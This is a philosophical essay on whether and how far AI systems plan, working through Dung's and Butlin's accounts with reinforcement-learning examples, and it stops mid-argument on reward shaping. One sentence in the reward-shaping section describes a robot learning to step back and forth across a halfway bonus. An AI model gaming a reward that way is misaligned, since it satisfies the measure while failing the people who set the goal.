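# Planning as a dimension of AI agency

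## Agents, rewards and the idea that planning comes in degrees

Planning, in the broadest sense, is acting now for the sake of something later. Artificial intelligence researchers build systems that do this in games, robots and software that runs on language models, and philosophers ask whether this makes the systems agents in any meaningful sense.

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces the word "agent" through AI research from a 1973 paper onwards. Researchers now apply it both to systems that learn to play hide-and-seek and to chains of language models that make medical decisions. Some writers have responded by treating agency as a matter of degree. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four characteristics that tend to raise a system's agency: how little its operators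 need to specify about how to reach a goal, how directly its actions affect the world, how far it acts as if built for a particular objective, and how much it plans for the long term. They give the example of a literature review. A person using a search engine has to type the queries, open the papers and write up the notes, while a more agentic system can do all of this when given only the topic.

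### The reinforcement-learning loop

Much of the argument about planning in machines concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Sutton and Barto, whose *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) is the field's standard textbook, use "agent" for the learner and decision maker and "environment" for everything it interacts with. A program that learns how fast to stir a vat of bacteria is an agent by this definition, whether or not it has agency in a richer sense.

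Suppose a kitchen robot is learning to make coffee. (The example is adapted from one in Julia Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide to the subject for philosophers of mind.) At each step, the robot receives a description of the current *state*, such as "beans whole", and picks an *action*, such as "grind". The environment then moves to a new state, "beans ground", and returns a number, the *reward*. The robot's designer decides what earns reward. In this example, grinding and brewing earn 0, and serving the cup earns 10. At the start, the robot can instead hand over a biscuit, which earns 2 and ends the run. A run from start to finish is called an *episode*.

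The *transition function*, written p(s′|s, a), gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. If the grinder jams one time in ten, grinding leads to "beans ground" with probability 0.9 and leaves the beans whole with probability 0.1. The robot does not have to know these probabilities. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

What the robot learns to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones usually counting for less:

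$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here γ, the *discount factor*, is a number from 0 to 1. With γ at 0.9 and a grinder that never jams, the coffee route is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 at the outset, against 2 for the biscuit. (With the jamming grinder, the value falls only to about 8.0, because the robot can try again.) With γ at 0.4, the coffee is worth only 1.6, so the biscuit is the better choice. At γ = 0, the robot is what Sutton and Barto call myopic. Only the next reward counts, so grinding is worth nothing.

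One more quantity matters for everything that follows, the *Q-value*:

$$q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a]$$

The Q-value is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following policy π. Grinding has a reward of 0, but for a robot that goes on to brew and serve, it has a Q-value of 8.1. The difference is roughly what philosophers mean by instrumental value. Almost nobody grinds beans for pleasure, and grinding is worth doing because of the coffee it makes possible.

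The robot could arrive at 8.1 by averaging the returns of many mornings. It could also use temporal-difference learning, which nudges each estimate towards the estimate made one step later. Haas gives the example of a forecaster who says on Monday that there is a 90 per cent chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday lowers it to 60. The method lowers the Monday estimate straight away, without waiting for Saturday. In the kitchen, the value of serving spreads back to brewing and then to grinding over successive mornings.

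The robot can do all this without representing a cup of coffee while it grinds. It can store a number for "grind", called a *cached value*, and look it up. Methods that work this way, with no representation of what leads to what, are *model-free*. *Model-based* methods also use a model of the environment, which predicts the next state and reward for a given state and action.

### From text prediction to agents with tools

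A language model first learns, in pre-training, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. Its predictions don't affect how the text continues, so unlike the coffee robot, it has no delayed consequences to learn about. Developers then usually train the model further with reinforcement learning, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token or a whole answer. The reward comes from people's preferences between answers, or from a check such as whether a program passes its tests. A token early in an answer can now affect a reward that comes hundreds of tokens later.

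Developers turn the model into an agent by putting it in a loop with tools. The model writes a request to search the web or run some code, other software carries out the request, and the result is added to the text the model continues from. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines agents as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" (quoted in Bent). Chai and Railton (2025) observe in *Agency in Humans and AI* that, for now, people mostly supply the goal, while the system is free to form sub-goals and carry out plans. Typically, the agent receives no reward while it works and the model's weights stay fixed, so any tendency to take steps that are useful only later must come from its training or from the text it is continuing.

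### Dung's five dimensions

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2025) develops a theory in which agency comes in degrees. He places each system at a point in a five-dimensional space and calls that point its *agency profile*.

*Goal-directedness* is the basic dimension, since Dung holds that a system with none of it is not an agent. Following Daniel Dennett, he counts a system as minimally goal-directed if crediting it with goals helps to predict or understand what it does. Bacteria and chess programs meet this test, but tables and pocket calculators do not. At the higher level, the system must represent how good various outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and choose by calculating from both. *Autonomy* is functioning without outside prompting and, at its higher level, relying more on what the system has learned than on what its designer put in. *Efficacy*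 is affecting the world without a human in between. *Planning* is the fourth dimension. *Intentionality* is acting for reasons. Dung thinks a system can do this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them, and he leaves open whether something less would be enough.

A system can score high on some dimensions of agency and low on others. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only the eyes, scores high on everything except efficacy. On Dung's account, a language model that only returns text when prompted lacks both efficacy and autonomy, however good the text is. Connecting the same model to tools sharply increases its efficacy without changing its weights, so a profile should describe the system as people run it, not the model alone. There is often no answer to which of two systems is more of an agent, because Dung ranks one above the other only if it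 is at least equal on every dimension and ahead on at least one.

Dung counts planning as a dimension of agency for two reasons. A system that plans further ahead is better able to act on its own long-term goals, and it can detach itself from its immediate inputs. The coffee robot partly supports the first reason, since it reaches the coffee at γ = 0.9 but never at γ = 0. One could object that the goal belongs to the designer and not the robot, but Dung can treat that as a question of autonomy, which is an advantage of keeping the dimensions separate.

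It is harder to show that the robot is detached from present inputs. Its cached values let it pass up the nearest reward, but its policy still selects each action from the current state alone. A system that could work out what lies beyond the current state would have a better claim to detachment, so this half of Dung's case fits demanding kinds of planning better than the minimal kind.

Other writers who grade agency give planning a different role. Chai and Railton list seven capacities, including planning, which they pair with self-monitoring and describe as the capacity to formulate sequences of actions over time and carry them out. A sponge larva cannot do this, but it can swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a spot on a reef to anchor itself, and they see little reason to deny it some degree of agency. Bent is stricter and requires multi-step planning for any degree of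 agency.

### A definition with "and/or" in it

Dung adapts his definition of planning from Chan and colleagues, who measure it by how far a system's design or training equips it to pursue a goal through a series of decisions that build on each other over time, and/or to forecast events a long way ahead. Dung replaces "designed/trained" with "able". The change is sensible, since a system can have abilities its designers didn't intend or lack ones they hoped for. He adds that a system scores higher the further ahead it can plan.

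The "and/or" is a problem if it means that either half is enough, because a pure forecaster would then qualify. A climate model that projects temperatures to the year 2100 makes predictions over a very long horizon but decides nothing. Dung holds that nothing scores above zero on planning without some minimal goal-directedness, but this may not exclude a climate model. He credits large language models with the goal of accurate text prediction, on the grounds that this is the best way to predict their behaviour, and by the same reasoning a climate model could be credited with the goal of accurate forecasts.

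Requiring both halves has its own cost. The coffee robot's decisions hang together over time, yet it forecasts no future state, so it would fail. (A determined reader could let it back in. A Q-value is itself a prediction, of reward and not of states, and with γ near 1 it reaches a long way ahead.)

In practice, Dung separates planners from non-planners by a further condition, taken from the philosopher Patrick Butlin, that a planner must have learned to be sensitive to instrumental value. A climate model fails this condition because it has no actions that could be worth taking for what they make possible. The coffee robot meets it, and Dung says reinforcement learners in general do too, because their training favours the greatest total reward over the greatest immediate reward. He expects minimal planning in all mammals and many other animals. He considers making coherent plans over long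 periods a higher degree of planning, and expects it to go with general intelligence.

He also suggests three ways to assess how much planning ability a system has. The first is to look at its algorithm. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, simulates how a game might continue, and he takes that as enough to show some planning ability. The second is to look at its training. The third is to observe whether its behavior consistently serves its long-term goals at the expense of less important short-term ones. These tests are useful, but they may give different results for the same system because they measure different things that people call planning.

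### Other things that go by the name of planning

Sutton and Barto warn that different fields use "planning" in different ways, and their own definition differs from Dung's. They count as planning any computation that uses a model of the environment to produce or improve a policy. They write that methods that learn purely by trial and error are viewed as "almost the opposite of planning". The coffee robot with its cached values therefore plans to a minimal degree by Dung's definition but not at all by theirs.

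Their definition also does not specify how far ahead planning must look. One planning method in the book picks a state and an action at random, uses the model to generate the next state and reward, and updates one stored value from the result. This method looks only one move ahead, but it still counts as planning.

Another textbook, Poole and Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, grades planning only by how far an agent looks into the future when it decides what to do, which it calls the *planning horizon*. A dog that comes when called is acting for a reward it will get shortly. It plausibly does nothing for the sake of a goal months away, whereas people work hard now to get a holiday next year. Agents at the bottom of the scale do not consider the future at all. Above them, a doctor with time for one test and then one treatment has two stages to plan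 for, while a traveller who does not know how many steps the journey will take looks ahead only as far as the destination. The module that keeps a legged robot upright has to plan to keep going forever, because the robot can always fall over.

The dog in the example may work out that running to its owner will bring a biscuit, or it may come when called simply because doing so has brought biscuits in the past. Its behaviour would ordinarily look the same either way, and a scale of distance does not distinguish the two.

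In the philosophy of action, "planning" has another sense, which comes from Michael Bratman. In this sense, an agent with a plan is committed to a future action and does not keep reconsidering it. A system can use a model to look far ahead without having this commitment. A chess program, for example, may search many moves deep, play the best move it found, and start afresh once the opponent has replied.

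Dung's claim that reinforcement learners already plan, if only minimally, leaves three questions. The first is what a system must do, at minimum, to count as planning. If learned sensitivity to instrumental value is enough, the coffee robot plans without representing any future state, and anyone trained on Sutton and Barto will object that this is just learning. The second is whether passing up reward shows planning. Dung's behavioural test suggests that it does, yet the robot needed only a stored number to pass up the biscuit. The third is why learning should matter. An ordinary bean-to-cup machine also grinds before it brews, but only because its maker wired in that order, and grinding is just as useful for making coffee there as it is for the robot.

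## Minimal planning: learning what is useful for later

Dung borrowed his minimum condition for planning from a test for agency in Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022). Butlin asks whether AI researchers are right to call reinforcement learners "agents" when hardly anyone calls spam filters or image classifiers agents. He thinks they are right, because of how the systems learn.

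He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that an action is behaviour governed by thought. A bird learning to eat red pellets is one example. Whenever red pellets are in view, its visual system enters a certain state. When the bird pecks and the pellet tastes good, a link forms between that state and pecking. The link forms partly because the state occurs when red pellets are present, so Dretske says the bird now thinks there are red pellets in front of it and acts on the thought. A thermostat also has an internal state that tracks something and causes a response, but its maker put the link there, so on this theory it does not act.

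Butlin objects that Dretske's theory counts too many things as agents. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, assigns each picture a probability for each of 1,000 labels. In training, engineers adjust the network's weights to make the correct label more likely next time. Eventually some internal pattern correlates with pictures of pandas, and it causes the answer "panda" because of that correlation. That is enough for agency on Dretske's theory, yet AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. It has the function of labelling pictures, but having a function doesn't make something an agent, since a heart has the function of pumping blood and isn't one.

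### The instrumental view

Butlin therefore adds a requirement about what the learning responds to. On his *instrumental view*, something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. At least some of its outputs depend on its inputs, and they do so because of a process that includes learning.
2. This process is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about "input-output-input contingencies" influences it, and its function is to bring about more of a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes.

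An input-output-input contingency is a fact about what leads to what. For the coffee robot, one such fact is that grinding whole beans produces ground beans. The feedback is reward, and the process has to promote reward over the whole episode, not just at the next step.

Butlin requires the system to have learned to produce its outputs *because* of what they contribute over an episode. It is not enough for a system to learn something and, separately, do something useful for later. A robot programmed to get through one particular maze makes instrumentally useful moves without having learned them. AlexNet learns, but none of its outputs is instrumental.

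He connects this to the difference between functions and goals. Training preserves the weights in AlexNet that have the right effects, which gives those weights a function, much as natural selection gives the heart its function. A goal belongs to a whole system, and a system has one only if some of its outputs can be explained by what they tend to contribute to reward over an episode.

Dung uses the condition only to mark the lowest score above zero on the planning dimension. A bacterium that swims away from a poison but never learns is still an agent for Dung, with a planning score of zero, while Butlin's test excludes it from agency. Butlin lists making plans among the human abilities that do not seem essential to being an agent, and he does not offer his test as a theory of planning.

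### Which learning systems pass

AlexNet fails because its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. Butlin adds that it would still fail if its answers did have such an effect. If answering "panda" always brought up a batch of easier pictures, training would still compare each answer only with the correct label for that picture, so AlexNet could never learn to answer "panda" in order to get the easier batch.

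Programs that solve multi-armed bandit problems are harder to classify. The task, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), is to find out which of several machines pays best. The program learns from reward by trial and error, as the coffee robot does. But after every pull it faces the same machines with the same odds, so no pull can put it in a better position for the next one. Butlin concludes that systems for solving bandit problems are not generally agents.

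A gambler may try an unfamiliar machine for the sake of later pulls, because she will know more afterwards. That knowledge has a kind of instrumental value, but a simple bandit program doesn't learn to seek it. Its programmer sets it to pick a machine at random, say, one time in ten. A program that learned for itself when such experiments are useful would be harder to classify.

DQN, a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games at a human level, passes. It receives the pixels on the screen as its input and the game score as its reward. Many useful moves leave the score unchanged, and nobody tells DQN what a move is really worth. It adjusts its estimate of each move by a fraction of this quantity:

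$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Q(s, a) is the current estimate for the move it has just made, R is the reward it received, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best move in the situation that followed, s′. If the move led somewhere better than expected, its estimate goes up, even if R was zero. This is the same temporal-difference learning that the coffee robot used, with a neural network in place of a list of stored numbers. Because the formula includes s′, information about what leads to what influences the learning.

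That influence is much less direct in Monte Carlo control. A coffee robot that learned this way would follow one policy for many mornings and record, for every action it took in each state, the total reward it received over the rest of that morning. It would then average these totals, shift its policy towards the actions with the higher averages, and start again. The calculation doesn't include the fact that grinding led to ground beans. Butlin still counts the method as meeting the condition, because the states an action leads to affect the rewards that follow, and so affect the averages. A system can therefore meet the condition without representing, at any stage of its learning, what its actions lead to.

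R-Max, a model-based algorithm, keeps two tables, one of the predicted state after each action and one of the predicted reward in each state. To choose an action, it calculates the total reward for every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed length and takes the first step of the best one. It passes Butlin's test because it learned the tables and uses them to choose actions for what they lead to. DQN meets the same condition by sending credit backwards along a sequence of moves after making them, whereas R-Max evaluates the sequence before it moves.

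### A copy of an agent

Suppose DQN has mastered a game. Engineers record which move it makes on each of many screens, then train a second network to give the same moves, the way AlexNet was trained to give labels. The second network plays just as well. Butlin holds that this supervised mimic is not an agent.

His reason is that the mimic's training treated each pair of screen and move separately, and the feedback did not depend on where a move led. Instrumental value explains why the moves are good, because it shaped the training of DQN, whose moves became the mimic's data. But the mimic's own learning was not sensitive to instrumental value.

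This makes agency depend on a system's history. Engineers often stop training a system once it performs well enough and then run it with fixed weights. Butlin says such a system is still an agent because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. If the copying were perfect, DQN and its mimic would have identical weights, but only DQN would be an agent, and no experiment on the finished networks could show which one it was. Butlin similarly accepts that "swampman", a philosophers' example of a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent.

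He looks at history rather than the moment of choice because neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning when it produces an output, which makes it hard to tell them apart by their reasoning at that moment.

The mimic is a harder case for Dung, who defines planning by what a system is *able* to do and counts it as a virtue of his theory that agency can have different origins. Two networks with identical weights have the same abilities. He could give the mimic a score for planning, since its moves are learned and serve later rewards. Or he could agree with Butlin that planning depends partly on a system's history. The choice matters for language models, which are first trained to imitate human writing.

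### Language models that only predict text

Butlin argues that a language model with nothing but pre-training is not an agent. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent must have learned to produce outputs for their instrumental value.
2. A system can learn this only if its outputs affected its later inputs during training, and only if it has a way to evaluate sequences of outputs.
3. In pre-training, a model's prediction does not affect the text it sees next, and the feedback is simply the word that actually came next.
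4. So a model with only pre-training has not learned to produce outputs for their instrumental value, and is not an agent.

He thinks the way people use these models obscures the point. When a model generates text, the software adds each word to the input for the next one, so the model's outputs do affect its later inputs. But the model had no chance to learn to exploit this during pre-training. *instrumentality makes agents agenty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar contrast. If a game takes thousands of moves before any reward arrives, a reinforcement learner's policy has to consist almost entirely of intermediate steps, whereas a predictor that is graded immediately on every output takes no such steps.

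The second premise is too strong, because a system can learn instrumental value from someone else's moves. DQN, for example, could train on a log of another player's games that records each screen, move, change in score and next screen. It could apply its formula to every entry and credit the other player's earlier moves for later changes in score, even though its own outputs never affected the games. The log needs enough variety for this to work well. The premise should require only that the learning rule take account of what followed each move. Pre-training fails even this weaker requirement, because its rule compares each prediction with the next word and never scores what a sequence of words leads to.

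The case is harder when the training data includes rewards. *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents*, another forum post, describes training a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict sequences of actions, states and rewards. The network can learn which actions tend to come before a high score, and a user can then ask it for those actions. So information about what leads to what does influence its learning. However, the training doesn't *promote* reward, because the network learns to predict losing games as faithfully as winning ones. The preference for winning comes from the user, so I read Butlin's second condition as narrowly excluding this system too.

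A different objection is that predicting what agents write may require learning how agents choose. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) claims that language models sometimes infer partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions while predicting the next word, and that these representations help cause the prediction, much as a writer's intentions cause what she writes. If a woman in a story wants coffee and has just filled the grinder, a model will predict the next sentence better if it has learned what grinding is for. People often write about doing one thing for the sake of another, so a good predictor could learn a great deal about instrumental relations.

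Butlin can partly answer this by appealing to the mimic, because the people who wrote the text did the instrumental reasoning and the model copies the result. He also grants that models of this kind can learn to predict the consequences of actions, and calls this a crucial step on one route to agency. A chatbot would be taking instrumental actions if, besides predicting how a user would respond, it could evaluate the states the conversation might reach and use both abilities to choose its words.

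But I don't think this settles the matter. R-Max also fills in its table of next states by something very like prediction, and it passes because it has a procedure for using the table to choose actions. If pre-training produced a similar procedure in a language model, it isn't obvious why the procedure's origin in prediction should disqualify the model. Butlin says that even a model that learned to look ahead at possible words would not be an agent if it did so only to make the next word more likely to be correct. Yet if the writer of the text chose her words for what they would lead to, the same internal process might serve both to predict the next word and to choose words for what they lead to. Studies of language models' internals would need to establish whether they contain such a process.

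Experiments on what models say they prefer are weaker evidence. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. One start might give a 70 per cent chance of the good ending and the other a 20 per cent chance. If a model values the good ending at 10 and the bad one at 0, and values the starts only for what they lead to, it should value them at 7 and 2. The paper found that values calculated this way fit models' preferences increasingly well, and suggested that goal-directed planning was emerging. But the scenarios contain no actions, and a model can know that a 70 per cent chance of something good beats a 20 per cent chance without ever acting on that knowledge.

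*Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports a test of whether models act on the preferences they state. Models could bring about outcomes they had said they preferred by changing the quality of their answers. They changed the quality when the prompt urged them to make an effort, gave them a role to play or contained signs of harm, but not when it offered a preferred outcome. This is a good reason to doubt that the stated preferences motivate anything. It doesn't rule out minimal planning, because a model indifferent to those outcomes could still write one line of a calculation in order to work out the next.

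### What reinforcement training changes

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which the language model serves as the policy. This training supplies the feedback that pre-training lacks. Whether it meets Butlin's condition depends on what counts as one action.

Suppose developers ask a model for 17 × 24 and give it a reward of 1 if its final answer is 408. If the whole answer is a single action, the episode ends after one step, and the next question doesn't depend on what the model wrote. This is close to a bandit problem, except that the question changes each time, and it fails for the same reason.

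If each token is treated as an action, the same training consists of episodes with many steps. Writing "17 × 20 = 340" gets no reward itself, but it becomes part of the text the model continues from and makes the correct answer, 408, more likely. Suppose the model is right nine times in ten when it starts with working and three times in ten when it starts with a guess, so the expected returns are 0.9 and 0.3. Training will then make working more common because it makes a correct answer more likely later.

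These are two descriptions of one process. In the simplest version of the training method, the change to the model's weights is proportional to either side of this equation:

$$R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the question, y is the answer, y_t is one token of the answer, y_{<t} is the text before that token, and θ is the set of weights. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which to change the weights to make an output more likely. The left side treats the answer as one action with reward R, while the right side gives every token credit for the same R. The two sides are equal because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So if the model passes a test under one description and fails it under the other, the result depends on something besides the change in the weights.

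I think the description in tokens is better, because the model produces its answer token by token, and each token becomes part of its next input. The method also resembles Monte Carlo control, which passes even though it only records the total reward that followed each action. However, Butlin treats whole sentences as the outputs of translation systems that use *beam search*. These systems build several candidate sentences internally and compare their probabilities before outputting one, and he denies that this is enough for agency. But a chatbot normally commits to each token as it goes and has to continue from there, so it depends more on early tokens that make later ones easier.

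Butlin has since written about this case in *The agency in language agents*, which PhilPeople, an online index of philosophers' work, lists as forthcoming in the journal *Inquiry*. A set of university course slides, *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, summarises the article. According to the slides, he accepts that reinforcement learning makes a chatbot sensitive to instrumental value at the level of tokens, with the qualification that training covers the response to one prompt and not a whole conversation.

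This limit matters when a model needs more information from a user. If she wants help with a program, asking which version she is running can be useful because her reply will make a better answer possible. If training stops at the end of the model's question, the user's reply never affects the reward. A rater may still score the question highly because she can see that a reply would allow a better answer. In that case, the rater has judged the question's instrumental value, and the model has learned to ask good questions much as the mimic learned to make good moves.

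Training with tools over many turns removes most of this difficulty. A model learning to fix software can run the tests, read the error message, edit a file and run the tests again. Running the tests doesn't fix the program, but it changes the model's next input by adding text from outside the model. If the final reward depends on whether the program works, training can strengthen the habit of running tests because of the repairs it makes possible. This meets both of Butlin's conditions even if a whole turn counts as one action.

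Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, associate reinforcement learning of this kind with goal-setting, long-term planning and self-reflection. The minimal condition requires only that early outputs affect later inputs, and that the reward comes late enough for training to take this effect into account.

How developers trained a model before they put it in a loop also matters. Software can connect a model to tools even if its reinforcement learning covered only single answers. The resulting system is an agent in the engineer's sense, but training never adjusted its weights to make one turn useful for the next.

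Such a system might still learn while it runs. According to the course slides, the later article defines an agent as anything that can produce outputs that may be explained by its sensitivity to instrumental value. A system has this sensitivity if it modifies itself, whether or not its weights change, in response to information about goals, so that it becomes more likely to act in ways that serve those goals over several steps.

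In the slides, Butlin judges several such systems. He now considers a chatbot without fine-tuning, which he flatly ruled out in 2022, a borderline case, depending on whether it learns systematically enough from the text in its prompt. He does count *generative agents*, 25 simulated characters in a small virtual town. Each has a store of memories, and the software regularly prompts a language model to draw general lessons from them and to decide what the character should do next. He also counts, without reservation, Reflexion, a design in which a language agent evaluates its own attempts and uses what it finds. In both of these systems, much of the relevant learning takes place in the stored text around the model.

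### Stricter tests for agency

Other philosophers set stricter conditions for agency. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, require that a system's accessible history, adaptive repertoire and environment always influence its actions and goals. They conclude that language models are not yet agents, but suggest that generative agents combined with modules from Coscientist, another system built around language models, might be. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, hold that language models do not meet the conditions for autonomous agency.

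In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Facal (2026) reports a similar range of views from a symposium held that May. Clémence Bergerot, who studies reinforcement learning and cognitive science, argued that an agent must be distinct from its environment, be able to influence it, and pursue outcomes that matter to the agent itself. She found only rudimentary versions of these features in reinforcement learners, partly because designers specify the learners' goals. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, preferred to distinguish minimal, intentional and rational agency rather than ask whether AI systems are "really" agents.

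Much of this disagreement is about whose goals a system pursues, and one can accept Bergerot's point and still count a system as a minimal planner. A model that learned to run tests before editing code has learned what is useful for later, even if its developers chose the goal. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) is a more direct challenge because it holds that agency requires the ability to form counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. R-Max can calculate what would happen if it did something else, so it arguably meets this requirement. A robot that learned by Monte Carlo control would not, because it has only a stored number for each action.

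### Must a planner understand?

Dung's text supports both readings. He writes that a planning system "must understand" that an outcome might be good for it because that outcome makes a desired state attainable later. A few sentences later, he says that any system with a learned sensitivity to instrumental value has a minimal capacity for planning.

Understanding this in the literal sense would mean representing the outcome, the later state and the connection between them. R-Max comes close, since its tables contain all three. The coffee robot does not, because its cached value for "grind" doesn't represent ground beans or cups of coffee. The robot acquired that value only because grinding leads to coffee, but it has no representation of this fact.

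Dung could reply that he means "understand" loosely. He credits systems with goals whenever this helps predict or explain what they do, and he might treat understanding the same way. That would fit his claim that reinforcement learners in general are sensitive to instrumental value. It fits less well with his remark that even minimal planning depends on a non-trivial degree of intelligence, because Monte Carlo control can work with just a short list of averages.

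A better fix would be to require understanding only at a higher level of planning. Dung already does something like this for goal-directedness, where only the higher level requires a system to represent outcomes. Below that level is *habitual* control, in which a system learns which actions tend to be rewarded. A minimal planner can use habitual control, but a planner that understands why a step is useful needs something more like R-Max.

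### A floor that lets in nearly everything

Even with that repair, nearly every reinforcement learner counts as a planner. Reinforcement learning by definition aims to maximize cumulative reward, so the main exceptions are bandit programs and learners with a discount factor of zero. Critics can fairly complain that Dung uses "planning" for what most people in the field would call learning from delayed reward.

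The natural reply is that the minimum for a dimension is meant to be low. Dung counts bacteria as goal-directed and a video-game program as autonomous, which doesn't imply that either has much agency. The minimum for planning does exclude some sophisticated systems, including AlexNet, and it reflects a real difference in how systems learn. But knowing that a system meets the minimum tells us little about it. A coffee robot with three stored numbers and a model that has learned to work through a long programming task both score above zero, and the interesting differences between them are higher up the scale.

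This reply works for systems that seem to qualify as planners too easily, but the same condition also excludes systems that seem to be planners. One example is a route finder that receives a complete road map from its programmer, compares every route and picks the shortest. In AI, this is a standard example of a planner, and Butlin uses the word in the same way. He denies that such programs are agents, because they have not learned anything. If Dung applies the learning condition strictly, the route finder scores zero for planning, while a robot that has merely averaged its past rewards scores above zero. Yet Dung also says that knowing AlphaGo runs simulations is enough to know it has some planning ability, and the route finder examines possible futures too. The learning condition is too strict for this program, so Dung needs an independent reason for requiring planners to learn.

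## Does giving up reward now for more later show planning?

When a system passes up a small reward for a larger one later, it is natural to say that it planned to. Dung's behavioural test takes such behaviour, if it is consistent, as a sign of long-term planning. The reasoning behind this is roughly:

1. The system gives up the larger immediate reward.
2. It does so because of a reward it can get later.
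3. So it plans.

The first step assumes we can tell which reward is immediate, and the word "because" in the second step can mean several things. Both problems appear in an example small enough to work through by hand.

### Invest or take

A system starts in state S0, where it has two actions. "Take" gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. "Invest" gives a reward of −1 and leads to state S1, where the only action, "collect", gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Investing therefore gives 3 less than taking at the first step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the total discounted reward is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 for investing and 2 for taking. Investing is better whenever −1 + 10γ > 2, or γ > 0.3.

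Suppose the system learns by Q-learning, the method DQN uses, and all its estimates start at zero. Its learning rate is 0.5, so each update moves an estimate halfway towards its target, which is the reward plus 0.9 times the best estimate for the next state. An experimenter has the system invest in every episode to make sure it learns about S1.

| Episode | Estimate for "invest" | Estimate for "collect" |
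|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 3.625 | 8.75 |

In the first episode, the estimate for S1 is still zero, so the target for investing is −1 and the estimate for investing drops to −0.5. Collecting then brings 10, which raises the estimate for collecting to 5. In the second episode, the target for investing is −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, and halfway from −0.5 to 3.5 is 1.5. In the third, the estimate for investing reaches 3.625, which is more than taking is worth. The system will then invest if it picks the action with the higher estimate, and with more episodes the estimate for investing approaches 8. Like the coffee robot, the system compares stored numbers without computing what will follow.

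After the first episode, the estimates are −0.5 for investing and 0 for taking, which the system has not yet tried. A system that always picked the action with the higher estimate would now take, discover that taking gives a reward of 2, and never invest again. Engineers therefore usually make learners try actions at random some of the time. An early investment may be one of these random trials, in which case the system gives up the reward of 2 before it has learned any reason to. A single sacrifice is thus weak evidence of planning, and Dung is right to ask for consistency.

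### Four ways to make the same choice

After training, the Q-learner invests by looking up its cached values. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) compare this to "System 1", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. They argue that such behaviour can still be purposeful, since many philosophers accept that people act intentionally out of habit, without deliberating. If they are right, evidence that a system gave up reward on purpose does not show that it planned to.

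Three other systems would make the same choice. One has a model of the two states, calculates that the routes are worth 2 and 8, and picks the route worth 8. Another follows a rule its programmer wrote, "in S0, invest". The third is a network that learned to copy the choices of somebody who invests.

The later reward helps explain the choice in all four systems, though in different ways. The look-ahead system uses the 10 in a calculation before acting. The Q-learner received the 10 in earlier episodes, which raised its estimate. The written rule's programmer thought about the 10, and the copy's demonstrator probably did too. So the second step of the argument is true of all four in some sense, but it would be odd to conclude that the written rule plans. Dung's requirement of learning excludes the written rule. The copy is the same hard case as the supervised mimic of DQN.

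Retraining a system with a different later reward can show whether it learned from that reward. If collecting gave a reward of 3, investing would be worth −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7, which is less than the 2 from taking. A Q-learner trained from scratch with this reward would learn to take, whereas the written rule would still invest. This difference is good evidence that the later reward shaped the Q-learner's choice, which is what minimal planning requires. But a look-ahead system with a correct model would also take, so distinguishing it from the Q-learner requires other tests, such as changing the reward after training.

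### Moving the reward

The first step of the argument is less certain than it seems, because designers decide when a system receives its reward. Learning is slow when reward comes late, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress. This practice, called *reward shaping*, can teach unintended behavior. For example, a robot that earns a bonus each time it reaches the halfway point may learn to step back and forth across it.

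Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a kind of shaping that avoids such mistakes. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the designer of the invest-or-take task sets the potentials at 8 for S0, 10 for S1 and 0 for the end of the episode, and uses 0.9 for γ in the formula. The rewards become:

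| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Take | 2 | 2 + 0 − 8 = −6 |
| Invest | −1 | −1 + 9 − 8 = 0 |
| Collect | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |

A learner with a discount factor of zero takes under the original rewards but invests under the shaped ones, because investing now gives an immediate reward of 0 and taking gives −6. It then acts exactly as the far-sighted learner did, without giving up any immediate reward.

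For a learner with γ = 0.9, the shaping makes no difference to which action is better. Taking is now worth −6 instead of 2, and investing is worth 0 instead of 8, so investing is still ahead by 6. This works for any path because each potential that one step adds, the next step subtracts:

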